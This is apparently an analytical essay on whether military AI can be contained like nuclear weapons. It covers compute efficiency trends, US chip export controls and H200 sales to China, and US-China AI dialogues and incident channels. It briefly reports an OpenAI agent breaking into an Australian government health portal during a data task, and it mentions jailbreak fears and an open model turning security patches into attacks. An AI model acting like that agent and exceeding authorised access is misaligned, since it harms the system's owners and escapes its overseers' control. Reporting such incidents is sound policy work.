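The table starts from the 32,000-chip training run used earlier to judge what satellites could detect, with the same chips and 90-day duration.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 17,800 chips | 9,900 | 5,500 |
| 3-fold | 10,700 | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| 6-fold | 5,300 | 890 | 150 |

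At the threefold rate, a country could complete the run with about 1,200 chips after three years. At the sixfold rate, it would need about 150, which would fit in two shipping containers. Satellite searches become unreliable below about 10,000 chips, and the run would need fewer than that after about eight months at the fastest rate and two years at the slowest.

Nobody knows precisely how fast the compute needed for a given AI capability is falling. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of skill at predicting text had halved about every eight months since 2012 (plausible range 5 to 14 months), which is a 2.8-fold reduction each year (range 1.8 to 5.3). Skill at predicting text is also only a rough guide to useful ability, and some new methods save compute mainly in very large runs, so they would help a small country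 less.

Estimates for individual models vary even more. According to Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V3 scored higher in December 2024 than the original GPT-4 of March 2023, with about a sixth of the training compute. This implies that the compute needed for a given level of capability fell roughly 2.8-fold a year. But in January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of GPT-5's compute and came within two points of its score, less than six months after GPT-5's release. Better methods alone can hardly explain such a steep fall. Epoch AI labels its estimate of GPT-5's compute speculative, OpenAI may have used more compute than it needed to, and Moonshot is one of the companies accused of distillation.

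The training run that produced Kimi K2.5 was small. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, about 1,900 H100s could have completed it in 90 days on less than 3 MW, and a satellite search might well miss a site of that size. Moonshot presumably used more chips for earlier experiments.

Nuclear engineers took decades to achieve a nearly fifty-fold saving in enrichment. Even at a threefold saving a year, AI developers would match that in about three and a half years.

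### Is an older model good enough for war?

Efficient methods help the leaders too. They can use their original 32,000 chips, or many more, to build something better, so other countries can pass the leaders' level from last year without catching up. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took 5 × 10^26 operations, enough to occupy 160,000 H100s for 90 days. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

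How much this matters depends on the use. In air combat the side with the better aircraft has an advantage, so a country might gain a lot by keeping its enemies a year behind. But an old bomb design can still destroy a city, and some uses of AI are closer to the bomb, because the existence of a better model elsewhere doesn't help the victim of an attack. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

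Horowitz and Kahn argue that control will become even harder if open models prove good enough for core military work, such as intelligence, logistics and autonomous systems. For business use, this may already have happened. The research firm RedMonk thinks open models became good enough between April and July 2026, depending on the definition, according to a Japanese report by @IT, *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) claims that both open and closed models can handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its comparison uses the length of task that a model completes half the time, a success rate few commanders would accept in a targeting system.

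Many military systems also need data, engineering and practice that a country cannot download. Software that finds submarines must be trained on recordings of submarines, which a few navies have spent decades collecting and do not share. Engineers then have to connect it to sonar, radios and weapons, and crews have to practise with it until they can tell when it is wrong. A country that obtained the world's best language model would still have to do all this work.

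This reply is strong when the system is complicated and the data are secret. It is much weaker for writing malicious software or sorting captured documents, which need little secret data and no new equipment. Secret data also give less protection in a long war, because both armies quickly gather their own drone footage.

### What could be held back, and for how long?

Small programs that recognise vehicles or steer a drone in its last seconds of flight need so little compute that they have already spread too widely to contain.

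The general abilities of commercial models reach other countries within about four to eight months under present practice. This delay may grow, as RedMonk finds that developers are taking longer to publish weights after announcing a model, increasingly for commercial reasons, @IT reports. A government ban on publishing weights would lengthen the delay more, but Washington recently debated one and decided against it, according to Mozilla. An American ban alone would achieve little, since other countries could still download Chinese models.

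If both governments stopped publication and somehow prevented theft and distillation, the delay would depend on how fast the threshold falls. At the rates in the table, a country with 1,000 chips would have to wait between two and six years before it could train a model that takes 32,000 today. It might wait longer if the leaders also kept their more efficient methods secret.

Even a short delay in the spread of AI hacking ability is useful. During the four to seven months before an open model catches up, defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and repair weaknesses. This only helps if they act in time, and they must repeat the work for each new generation of models.

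AI systems built on secret military data could stay out of other countries' hands for many years, perhaps as long as some nuclear technology has. Navies already guard their submarine recordings, for example, so limiting the spread of systems built on them requires no agreement between the United States and China. But this secrecy does not restrain those two rivals, because each can collect its own data.

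## Is withholding advanced chips like withholding bomb technology?

Withholding advanced chips is a form of denial, but it is more like CoCom's embargo on computers than like keeping a bomb design secret. Chips are ordinary commercial goods, and Chinese companies that cannot buy them can smuggle them, rent them abroad or use Chinese-made ones. The Chinese government has also started turning away American chips that the US government is willing to sell, whereas Soviet institutions spent years trying to get Western computers.

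### What Washington withholds

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. It closed loopholes a year later. In December 2024 it tightened the rules on machines and added more than 140 foreign organisations to the Entity List, which bars them from buying controlled American goods without a licence. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* explains that Washington also claimed authority over some foreign-made chip-making equipment that contains any American content. Washington had used a similar claim in 1970 to hold up the British computers for Serpukhov.

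In *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), the bureau said its 2024 rules were meant to impair China's ability to make chips for "the next generation of advanced weapon systems" and for AI.

These rules left Chinese companies free to rent the same chips in other countries. In November 2026 the bureau issued a rule to stop this (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to finish a training run of 10^26 operations. Suppliers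 also need licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to China.

### The H200 sales

In December 2025 President Trump reversed part of this policy by letting Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, which Nvidia designed to meet earlier limits, but two generations behind the company's newest chip. Under rules that took effect in January, sales to China could not exceed half of the quantity sold to American customers, as Financial Express reports in *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The government collected a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the United States. Sellers had to vet their customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips before delivery, whereas the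 computer deals of the 1970s relied on visits afterwards.

Few of these chips have legally reached mainland China. The internet companies ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 in the summer of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In November, the Singapore broadcaster CNA reported in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* that several companies had obtained about that many, and that another 600,000 were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports.

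On 17 November Nvidia confirmed that it had stopped the shipments but didn't explain why. *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, in The Straits Times, reports that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the previous quarter. Those sales are hard to reconcile with a stockpile of 600,000 chips. CNA's source on prices says a server with eight H200s cost about $300,000 on the unofficial market in late 2025, or $37,500 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy only 64,000. Nvidia may have recorded most of the sales in other quarters or not recorded them yet, but the 600,000 figure also comes from only two unnamed people.

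Beijing has reasons to refuse chips that Chinese companies want. It doesn't want to depend on an American supplier that Washington could cut off, and it wants Chinese chipmakers to have customers. It reportedly also fears that the chips contain hidden vulnerabilities, since they pass through the United States on their way to China. Pakistan had the same fear about American locks for its nuclear weapons.

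### Smuggled and rented chips

Even the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling far exceeds the number of H200s that have legally reached mainland China. The Commerce and Justice departments say they have charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, over chips worth billions of dollars (Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*). Chinese buyers seem fairly relaxed about the smuggling. Before the H200 was legal to sell to China, a Beijing professor openly said that his laboratory had eight, according to SlashGear's *Powerful Nvidia AI Chips Are Already In China*, which draws on a Reuters investigation. Reuters also suggested that some had reached military facilities.

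The US government was slow to act on its largest known case of suspected chip diversion. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, spent about $2 billion on Nvidia processors and allegedly sent some to China or let Chinese companies use them. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Commerce did not add the company to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, as Raj recounts in *Explained*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, Trump suggests that his commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. CoCom's members bent their rules to win orders, but the United States may have delayed enforcing its own for the sake of diplomacy.

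Chinese companies found it easier to rent advanced chips abroad than to smuggle them in. Senator Maria Cantwell has cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres (MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe*). Nuclear suppliers never faced this problem, because enriched uranium can't be used remotely.

### Cutting off access to a model

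The United States has also tried denying access to finished AI models. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, from using its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

Officials feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or bypass their safeguards against misuse. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities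 test future models before release.

The order cut off access within hours, which it could not have done for chips already in a Chinese data centre or a bomb design already in Moscow. It worked because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled and had not published the weights. But the order was crude. It also cut off allies, much as the 1946 Act cut off Britain and Canada, and the National Security Agency reportedly lost access to Mythos. Five months later, the November rule removed an earlier, never-enforced control on exporting model weights (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

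### Chips compared with fissile material

| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of supply | Few countries have plants to make it | One company makes almost all of them, using machines from a few suppliers |
| Ease of detection | It is radioactive, and inspectors can measure it | They look like other electronics |
| Civilian demand | Small for bomb-grade material | Enormous |
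| Reuse | A bomb uses up its material when it explodes | The same chips can train one model after another |
| Copying the product | Every bomb needs its own material | Anyone with the weights can copy a model, but needs chips to run it |

Chips are easier to withhold than bomb technology only in the first row, and that advantage may not last. Horowitz and Kahn point out that Chinese companies have a strong commercial reason to catch up. Uranium exporters had less to fear from substitutes.

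Civilian demand makes withholding a technology much more expensive for the country doing it. CoCom's members quarrelled over computer orders worth a few million pounds. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia card that American rules allow, worth over $35 billion in total at list price. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, though Nvidia expects other customers to make up the difference.

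Cheating is harder to catch with chips than with uranium because chips can be reused. Inspectors may notice missing uranium if a government takes it from a civilian plant to make a bomb, but no chips would be missing if a Chinese company let the army use them overnight. The November rule exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos for customers, but the same hardware could train a targeting program.

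Chips also lose their value faster than bomb material. Plutonium that a country acquires today will still work in a bomb decades from now, but an H200 will be outdated in a few years. This makes a mistaken sale less serious, but it also means the United States has to keep updating its list of what to withhold.

### Have the controls held China back?

The best evidence that withholding chips has held back Chinese AI companies is a leaked transcript whose authenticity DeepSeek has not confirmed. In it, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, tells investors in May 2026 that he wanted 200,000 chips from the Chinese company Huawei to train an advanced model and got 16,000. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei could make only about 750,000 that year for all of China's AI companies, and that Liang expected the shortage to last around three years. DeepSeek also tried repeatedly to train a model on Huawei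 chips, failed, and went back to Nvidia's. Chinese companies increasingly use domestic chips to run finished models and keep Nvidia chips for training.

Prices also suggest a shortage. By late October 2026, an H200 server in mainland China cost about $900,000, three times the price a year earlier. American controls explain only part of this increase, because Beijing was also blocking imports of hundreds of thousands of H200 chips.

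The controls have affected Chinese models much less than chips. By the rough estimates given earlier, the United States has at least fifteen times as much computing power as China, yet the best Chinese models trail American ones by months. Efficient training methods, distillation, and smuggled or rented chips have probably all helped. Nobody knows how good Chinese models would be without the controls, just as nobody knows how much CoCom contributed to the Soviet lag in computing.

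The controls probably affect the Chinese army less than Chinese companies. If the army needed 10,000 H100s, that would be about 1% of the country's stock, and the government could give it priority. A shortage would matter more if the army wanted to run very large numbers of AI systems at once, or if it depended on commercial developers for better models.

### Should the United States sell?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that selling advanced chips strengthens a rival's military. In January 2026 he likened the H200 sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The comparison goes too far, because a bomb is ready to destroy a city, while a country that receives H200s still has to build something with them. It could also build many of the same things with the chips it already has.

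A better argument for withholding the chips is the size of the sales. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would increase China's total stock by 30% to 60%, depending on which earlier estimate is right. They could complete about nineteen training runs of 10^26 operations at once. An American president who worried about Chinese military AI would need a good reason to allow the sales.

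Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that keeping American chips out of China helps Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that controlled H200 sales to China would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, American officials seem to have concluded that selling an older chip while withholding newer ones could slow China's push for chip independence. Both Nvidia and Anthropic have an interest in the outcome, since Nvidia profits from the sales and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips.

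Beijing seems to agree that imports would slow its own chipmakers. In late 2025 it considered making companies buy Chinese chips with every H200 (Reuters, *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February*, 2025), and it has since kept most H200s out. This supports the critics' view that bans encourage substitutes, as the American refusal to sell IBM computers encouraged France to create CII. But it also weakens their case for selling, because sales give the United States influence only if China relies on American chips, and Beijing will not let in enough to make China dependent again.

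The Chinese government sees the controls as an attempt to hold back its economy. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the November rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*). The Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed and threatened countermeasures (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*). The complaint about jurisdiction has some merit, since the rule governs what a Malaysian data centre may rent to a Chinese customer. Chinese experts told the newspaper that the rule would not stop the country's steady progress in AI, which is hard to reconcile with the shortage that Liang reportedly described.

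### Would denial help or hinder an agreement?

Rivals can still agree on other things while one denies technology to the other. CoCom was in full operation when Gromyko and Rusk worked out the core of the NPT. The November rule came out on the day Trump left for Asia, and VOA reports that he and Xi Jinping still reached an unwritten understanding there about human control of military AI.

Limits on the rivals' own AI would be harder to combine with withholding chips. If the two governments froze their computing power at today's levels, the United States would keep its large lead, and China would have the same complaint the Soviet Union had about the Baruch Plan. China might refuse any freeze until it had caught up or Washington offered it more chips.

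Withholding chips also makes a later agreement harder to verify. Any count of China's chips would have to include the smuggled ones, but their owners have good reason to hide them, because declaring them could expose their suppliers to prosecution and cut off future deliveries. Washington might have to promise not to punish anyone for chips that China declared. Without the controls, more of these chips would have arrived through ordinary sales, leaving records such as invoices and delivery addresses.

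On the other hand, denial gives the United States something to trade. It could offer chips in return for inspections, much as Western governments once sold computers to Soviet buyers who agreed to accept visits. Beijing's refusal of the H200 suggests that it would not give up much for older chips. Newer ones might interest it more, since Chinese dealers ask over three times as much for a server with Nvidia's Blackwell chips as for one with H200s. But they would also help China's military most, so Washington would have to trust the inspections before it delivered them. If Liang's reported forecast is right, Washington has about three years before Chinese factories make the offer much less attractive.

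## What have the United States and China agreed about AI?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents, and to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They have not agreed to limit the AI that either builds. In November 2026 Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in other military decisions, but neither government has put this in writing.

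### Geneva and Lima

At a summit near San Francisco in November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should discuss the dangers of AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Beijing naturally views any American proposal to restrict a technology "as being a trap".

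Sullivan also thinks that Chinese officials were less convinced than Americans that far more powerful AI was coming. Daniel Remler, who attended for the State Department, doubts that they were uninterested, since Chinese developers follow American work closely and complain that they lack the computing power to keep up. Chinese officials may take the risks more seriously as their own models improve if Sullivan is right, but if Remler is right, they were bargaining and will probably ask for chips again. In *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？*, a Chinese state television report, Chen (2026) says only that the two sides discussed AI's risks and its global governance.

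In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the American text that Lonergan quotes. This is much narrower than the agreement the Los Angeles Times describes, which would keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Under the Lima text, a president could still let AI identify incoming missiles and recommend a response, as long as he made the decision himself. Perry World House observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow AI that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing it.

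Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but it showed little interest until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. In May, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to resume the talks.

### The September agreement

Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. According to Lonergan, the Americans proposed a dialogue through which each country could notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. The leaders then approved the dialogue and a separate channel for reporting incidents.

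ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promises the next session "by November 2026", whereas China calls them the "AI Dialogue" and says the session will be "in November 2026". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese announcement does not use it. In its account of the leaders' meeting, China stated a broader principle, that AI "must be kept under human control", and said the two countries could jointly prevent its misuse.

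A few days later, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide. Spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep talking to Washington but wanted the UN to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union settled the main articles of the NPT between themselves before they took a draft to other countries.

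The two governments are running their AI dialogue through their trade talks. China's commerce ministry said they held the first dialogue there in September (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). This let them start quickly, because Bessent and He were already meeting regularly, but neither man has authority over armed forces. It also makes the dialogue vulnerable to trade disputes. The current trade truce expires in January, and in late November Beijing was objecting to reports of new American tariffs (Africanews' *China pushes back against US plans for new tariffs* (2026)).

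### What would count as an incident?

Neither announcement defines an incident. In VOA's report on the planned channel, the technology consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one likely trigger is an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The governments would probably exchange many more warnings if they followed Triolo's suggestion than if they limited themselves to the harms Chan describes.

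Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, would have the channel cover deliberate attacks that use AI as well as accidents during research. A government is unlikely to report its own attack, so covering attacks would mainly help with those by criminals or other third parties.

The two governments may also disagree about what is dangerous. Lonergan points out that China judges AI's security risks partly by whether they threaten the Communist Party's rule. Beijing might treat an AI system that spread banned political material as a serious incident, even if Washington considered the material ordinary speech.

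Even with a clear definition, a government can report only the incidents it knows about. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was collecting medical data broke into an Australian government health portal. According to Chen, OpenAI noticed only in August and told Australia on 10 September. If the agent had broken into a Chinese system instead, the White House could not have told Beijing about it for at least two months, and Chinese investigators might have found the intrusion and drawn their own conclusions by then. Triolo says both governments would first have to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents domestically, and would probably need technical staff to do this.

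Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, said in Chen's report in early October that he understood the channel was already working. That was probably premature, because in November Bessent still described it as something the two countries were setting up.

### How the 1963 hotline compares

During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed about half a day to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. In June 1963, American and Soviet diplomats signed a memorandum in Geneva to create a direct link between Moscow and Washington, and it opened that August. The link, often called the red telephone, was an encrypted telegraph line. Written messages reduced the risk of mistranslation and gave each leader time to think.

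The memorandum reserved the link for emergencies but did not define the term. This did little harm, because the leaders decided when to use it. In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, off Egypt. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were going to help it, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for an attack on Egypt.

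An American president might want to send much the same message about an AI agent. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche calls an AI hotline a step in the right direction. He says it is unclear how one government would now assure the other that AI agents inside the latter's sensitive infrastructure were not part of a deliberate attack. A hotline would let a government give that assurance quickly, but the other would still have to decide whether to believe it. In 1967 Soviet forces could check the American message by watching where the aircraft went. Chinese engineers could check whether an intrusion stopped after the warning, and the Americans could help them by explaining how the agent had got in. But the Chinese might also learn a useful way to attack American systems from that explanation, and Triolo thinks the channel's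 survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

The incident channel more closely resembles a later Cold War agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised in 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Such incidents were very rare and easy to recognise, whereas officials who monitor AI agents would have to pick out the dangerous cases from a great many minor ones.

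The hotline was a confidence-building measure, and Lonergan considers the new dialogue and incident channel to be measures of the same kind. Such measures are relatively easy to agree on because neither side gives up a weapon. But a hotline is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

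### What Bessent said before and after Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences on AI (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Besides the incident channel, he expected them to exchange good practice for testing models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Phoenix TV's Chinese-language report of the event, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), mentions the channel and the testing but not the human judgment. Two days after the event, the China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) complained that Washington was calling for cooperation while restricting technology exports, much as the Chinese delegates had in Geneva.

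Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent described the result on American television the next day, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", which would cover even a small decision by a single drone. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. Either of these later versions would allow a general to approve an offensive and leave the drones to choose their own targets. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, raises the same question of whether approval of the whole operation would be enough or a commander must confirm every strike.

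The Chinese accounts are vaguer. Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff (2026), and the Chinese embassy in Washington used similar words (Reuters' *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*). Centrum.cz notes that the foreign ministry's account mentions no specific limits on military systems. These statements are consistent with Bessent's account, but also with a conversation mostly about civilian AI. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the military understanding, and neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

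Bessent's interview is weak evidence that China has accepted a limit on its army, because no Chinese official has publicly said so, though the two presidents may well have reached the understanding he described. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Bessent insisted that the understanding had nothing to do with the competition over AI, and both countries are still arming. In September the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

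A recent American mistake shows that keeping people "involved" may mean little. Chen describes a CNN report from September about an AI system that helped American intelligence analysts and wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. People were involved throughout, yet American forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer looked more closely at the intelligence and discovered that a chatbot had helped to write it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must stay with humans, commanders under the pressure of war may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. Neither country could easily check the other's compliance.

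### The November session

The Taiwanese daily UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had confirmed the next session of the dialogue for 27 November, but it named no source for the date. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column published on 24 November, also places the session in November and suggests that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Neither government seems to have announced a result by early December. Trump and Xi were due to meet again that month at the G20 summit in the United States.

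Experts had expected little from the session. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic aim was for each country to explain how it sees the risks of advanced AI and what it can do at home to reduce them.

### Talks with other countries

The United States and China have also taken part in wider talks on military AI, but these have produced less agreement between them. At the first international summit on the subject, in The Hague in February 2023, both endorsed a general call for responsible use. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed document, but China did not. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of principles, but the United States and China did not.

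Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Decisions require consensus, so any participating government can block a treaty. The United States has preferred non-binding guidance and existing law to a new treaty. China has supported a ban, but its proposed definition covers only weapons that nobody can stop once they have started and that can learn to do more than their makers intended. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would require China to give up very little.

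### Which kinds of restraint are these?

| Item | What it asks of the two countries | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Discuss AI's risks | Confidence-building |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | Keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | A limit on use, as in arms control, but non-binding and unverified |
| Dialogue, September 2026 | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Confidence-building |
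| Incident channel, September 2026 | Warn each other of serious incidents | Confidence-building |
| Exchange of testing methods, which Bessent expects | Share ways to evaluate models before release | Help with safety |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026, in Bessent's account | Keep humans involved in major military operations | A limit on use, if China confirms it |

Lonergan's label fits the dialogue and the incident channel well. It fits the two statements on human control less well because, like arms control agreements, they concern how each country may use its own weapons. However, the statements have none of the features that made Cold War treaties enforceable.

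The table contains no non-proliferation commitments. Neither country has promised to keep any military AI from third parties, although Bessent said that Trump and Xi discussed at length in Shenzhen how to curb the spread of nuclear weapons (Minval's *Трамп и Си обсудили ограничения на применение искусственного интеллекта в военных целях*). The United States continues to restrict access to chips, but not under any agreement.

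Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two countries can agree to. He says China trails the United States in AI but is close enough to believe it can catch up. Chan says an AI arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He adds that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to allow talks, so a Chinese breakthrough might make even the current talks harder to sustain.

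Perry World House is more hopeful about agreements on AI in nuclear forces. It argues that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would apply to systems that will still be in development for years. This is a good answer to the worry that AI changes too fast for diplomacy, but it is weaker for cheap drones and hacking tools, which armies can adopt quickly.

At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, several Chinese experts rejected calls from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to slow AI development, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, wanted restrictions only on systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested treating AI like civil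 aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reporting. Washington and Beijing would need that kind of domestic reporting for their incident channel to work.

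## What agreements modelled on the nuclear case have been proposed?

Most of the proposals would let the leading powers go on building dangerous AI but would keep it from other countries or from terrorists, as the NPT does with nuclear weapons. A few would stop everyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence. None would put firm limits on the drones and targeting software that armies are buying now.

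### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement modelled on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. The United States and its democratic allies would form its core, and most other countries could join if they accepted its duties. Members would regulate their own AI developers, share the benefits of AI with poorer members, and keep advanced chips and dangerous models from countries that stayed out.

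The safety rules would cover only models that could contribute to a global catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers would test their most advanced models for such abilities before releasing them. Poorer members could choose benefits such as cheap access to models, help adapting them to local needs, or cash. O'Keefe warns against careless gifts of chips or model weights, because a country could leave the agreement and keep them.

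An international body would write the standards, and each government would put them into its own law. The body's experts would inspect members, as the IAEA's do, and members would also review each other, as governments already do to combat money laundering. Members could expel a country that broke the rules and cut it off from advanced chips and models.

That threat depends on controlling the supply of chips. O'Keefe says the United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the supply chain's value, but China is trying to build an independent one. The nuclear suppliers' group included the Soviet Union, whereas Chips for Peace might begin without China. O'Keefe accepts that the agreement would be seriously weakened if China's chip industry succeeded while the country was still outside the agreement. An expelled country could also download a Chinese open-weight model.

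O'Keefe says the agreement could at first look much like a new CoCom. That would be a coalition to deny China technology, which is very different from mutual restraint between rivals. It would also do little about military AI. O'Keefe thinks the agreement would work best if private companies built most of the advanced AI, but concedes that governments may be harder to hold to the rules when they develop AI themselves.

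Horowitz and Kahn think export controls only buy time before competitors catch up. They would rather set standards through bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, an approach that doesn't require withholding anything. This would suit civilian AI well. But airlines follow common standards because they want to land at foreign airports, and an army has no such reason to make its weapons acceptable to an enemy.

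### NPT+

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) describe an arrangement called "NPT+". A few leading powers, which could include both the United States and China, would keep the most advanced AI to themselves and agree on norms for using it. They would compensate other countries, partly by letting them use the models over the internet without giving them the weights.

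The leading powers could track chips that crossed borders and perhaps disclose their military doctrines, without needing to inspect each other closely. Tracking chips reveals much less than examining what a country does at home. The powers would offer help to countries that complied and put pressure on those that did not.

Like the NPT, this agreement would let both rivals keep what they have. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that great powers have less reason to fear cheating, because the tenth country to get a bomb changes the balance of power far less than the first.

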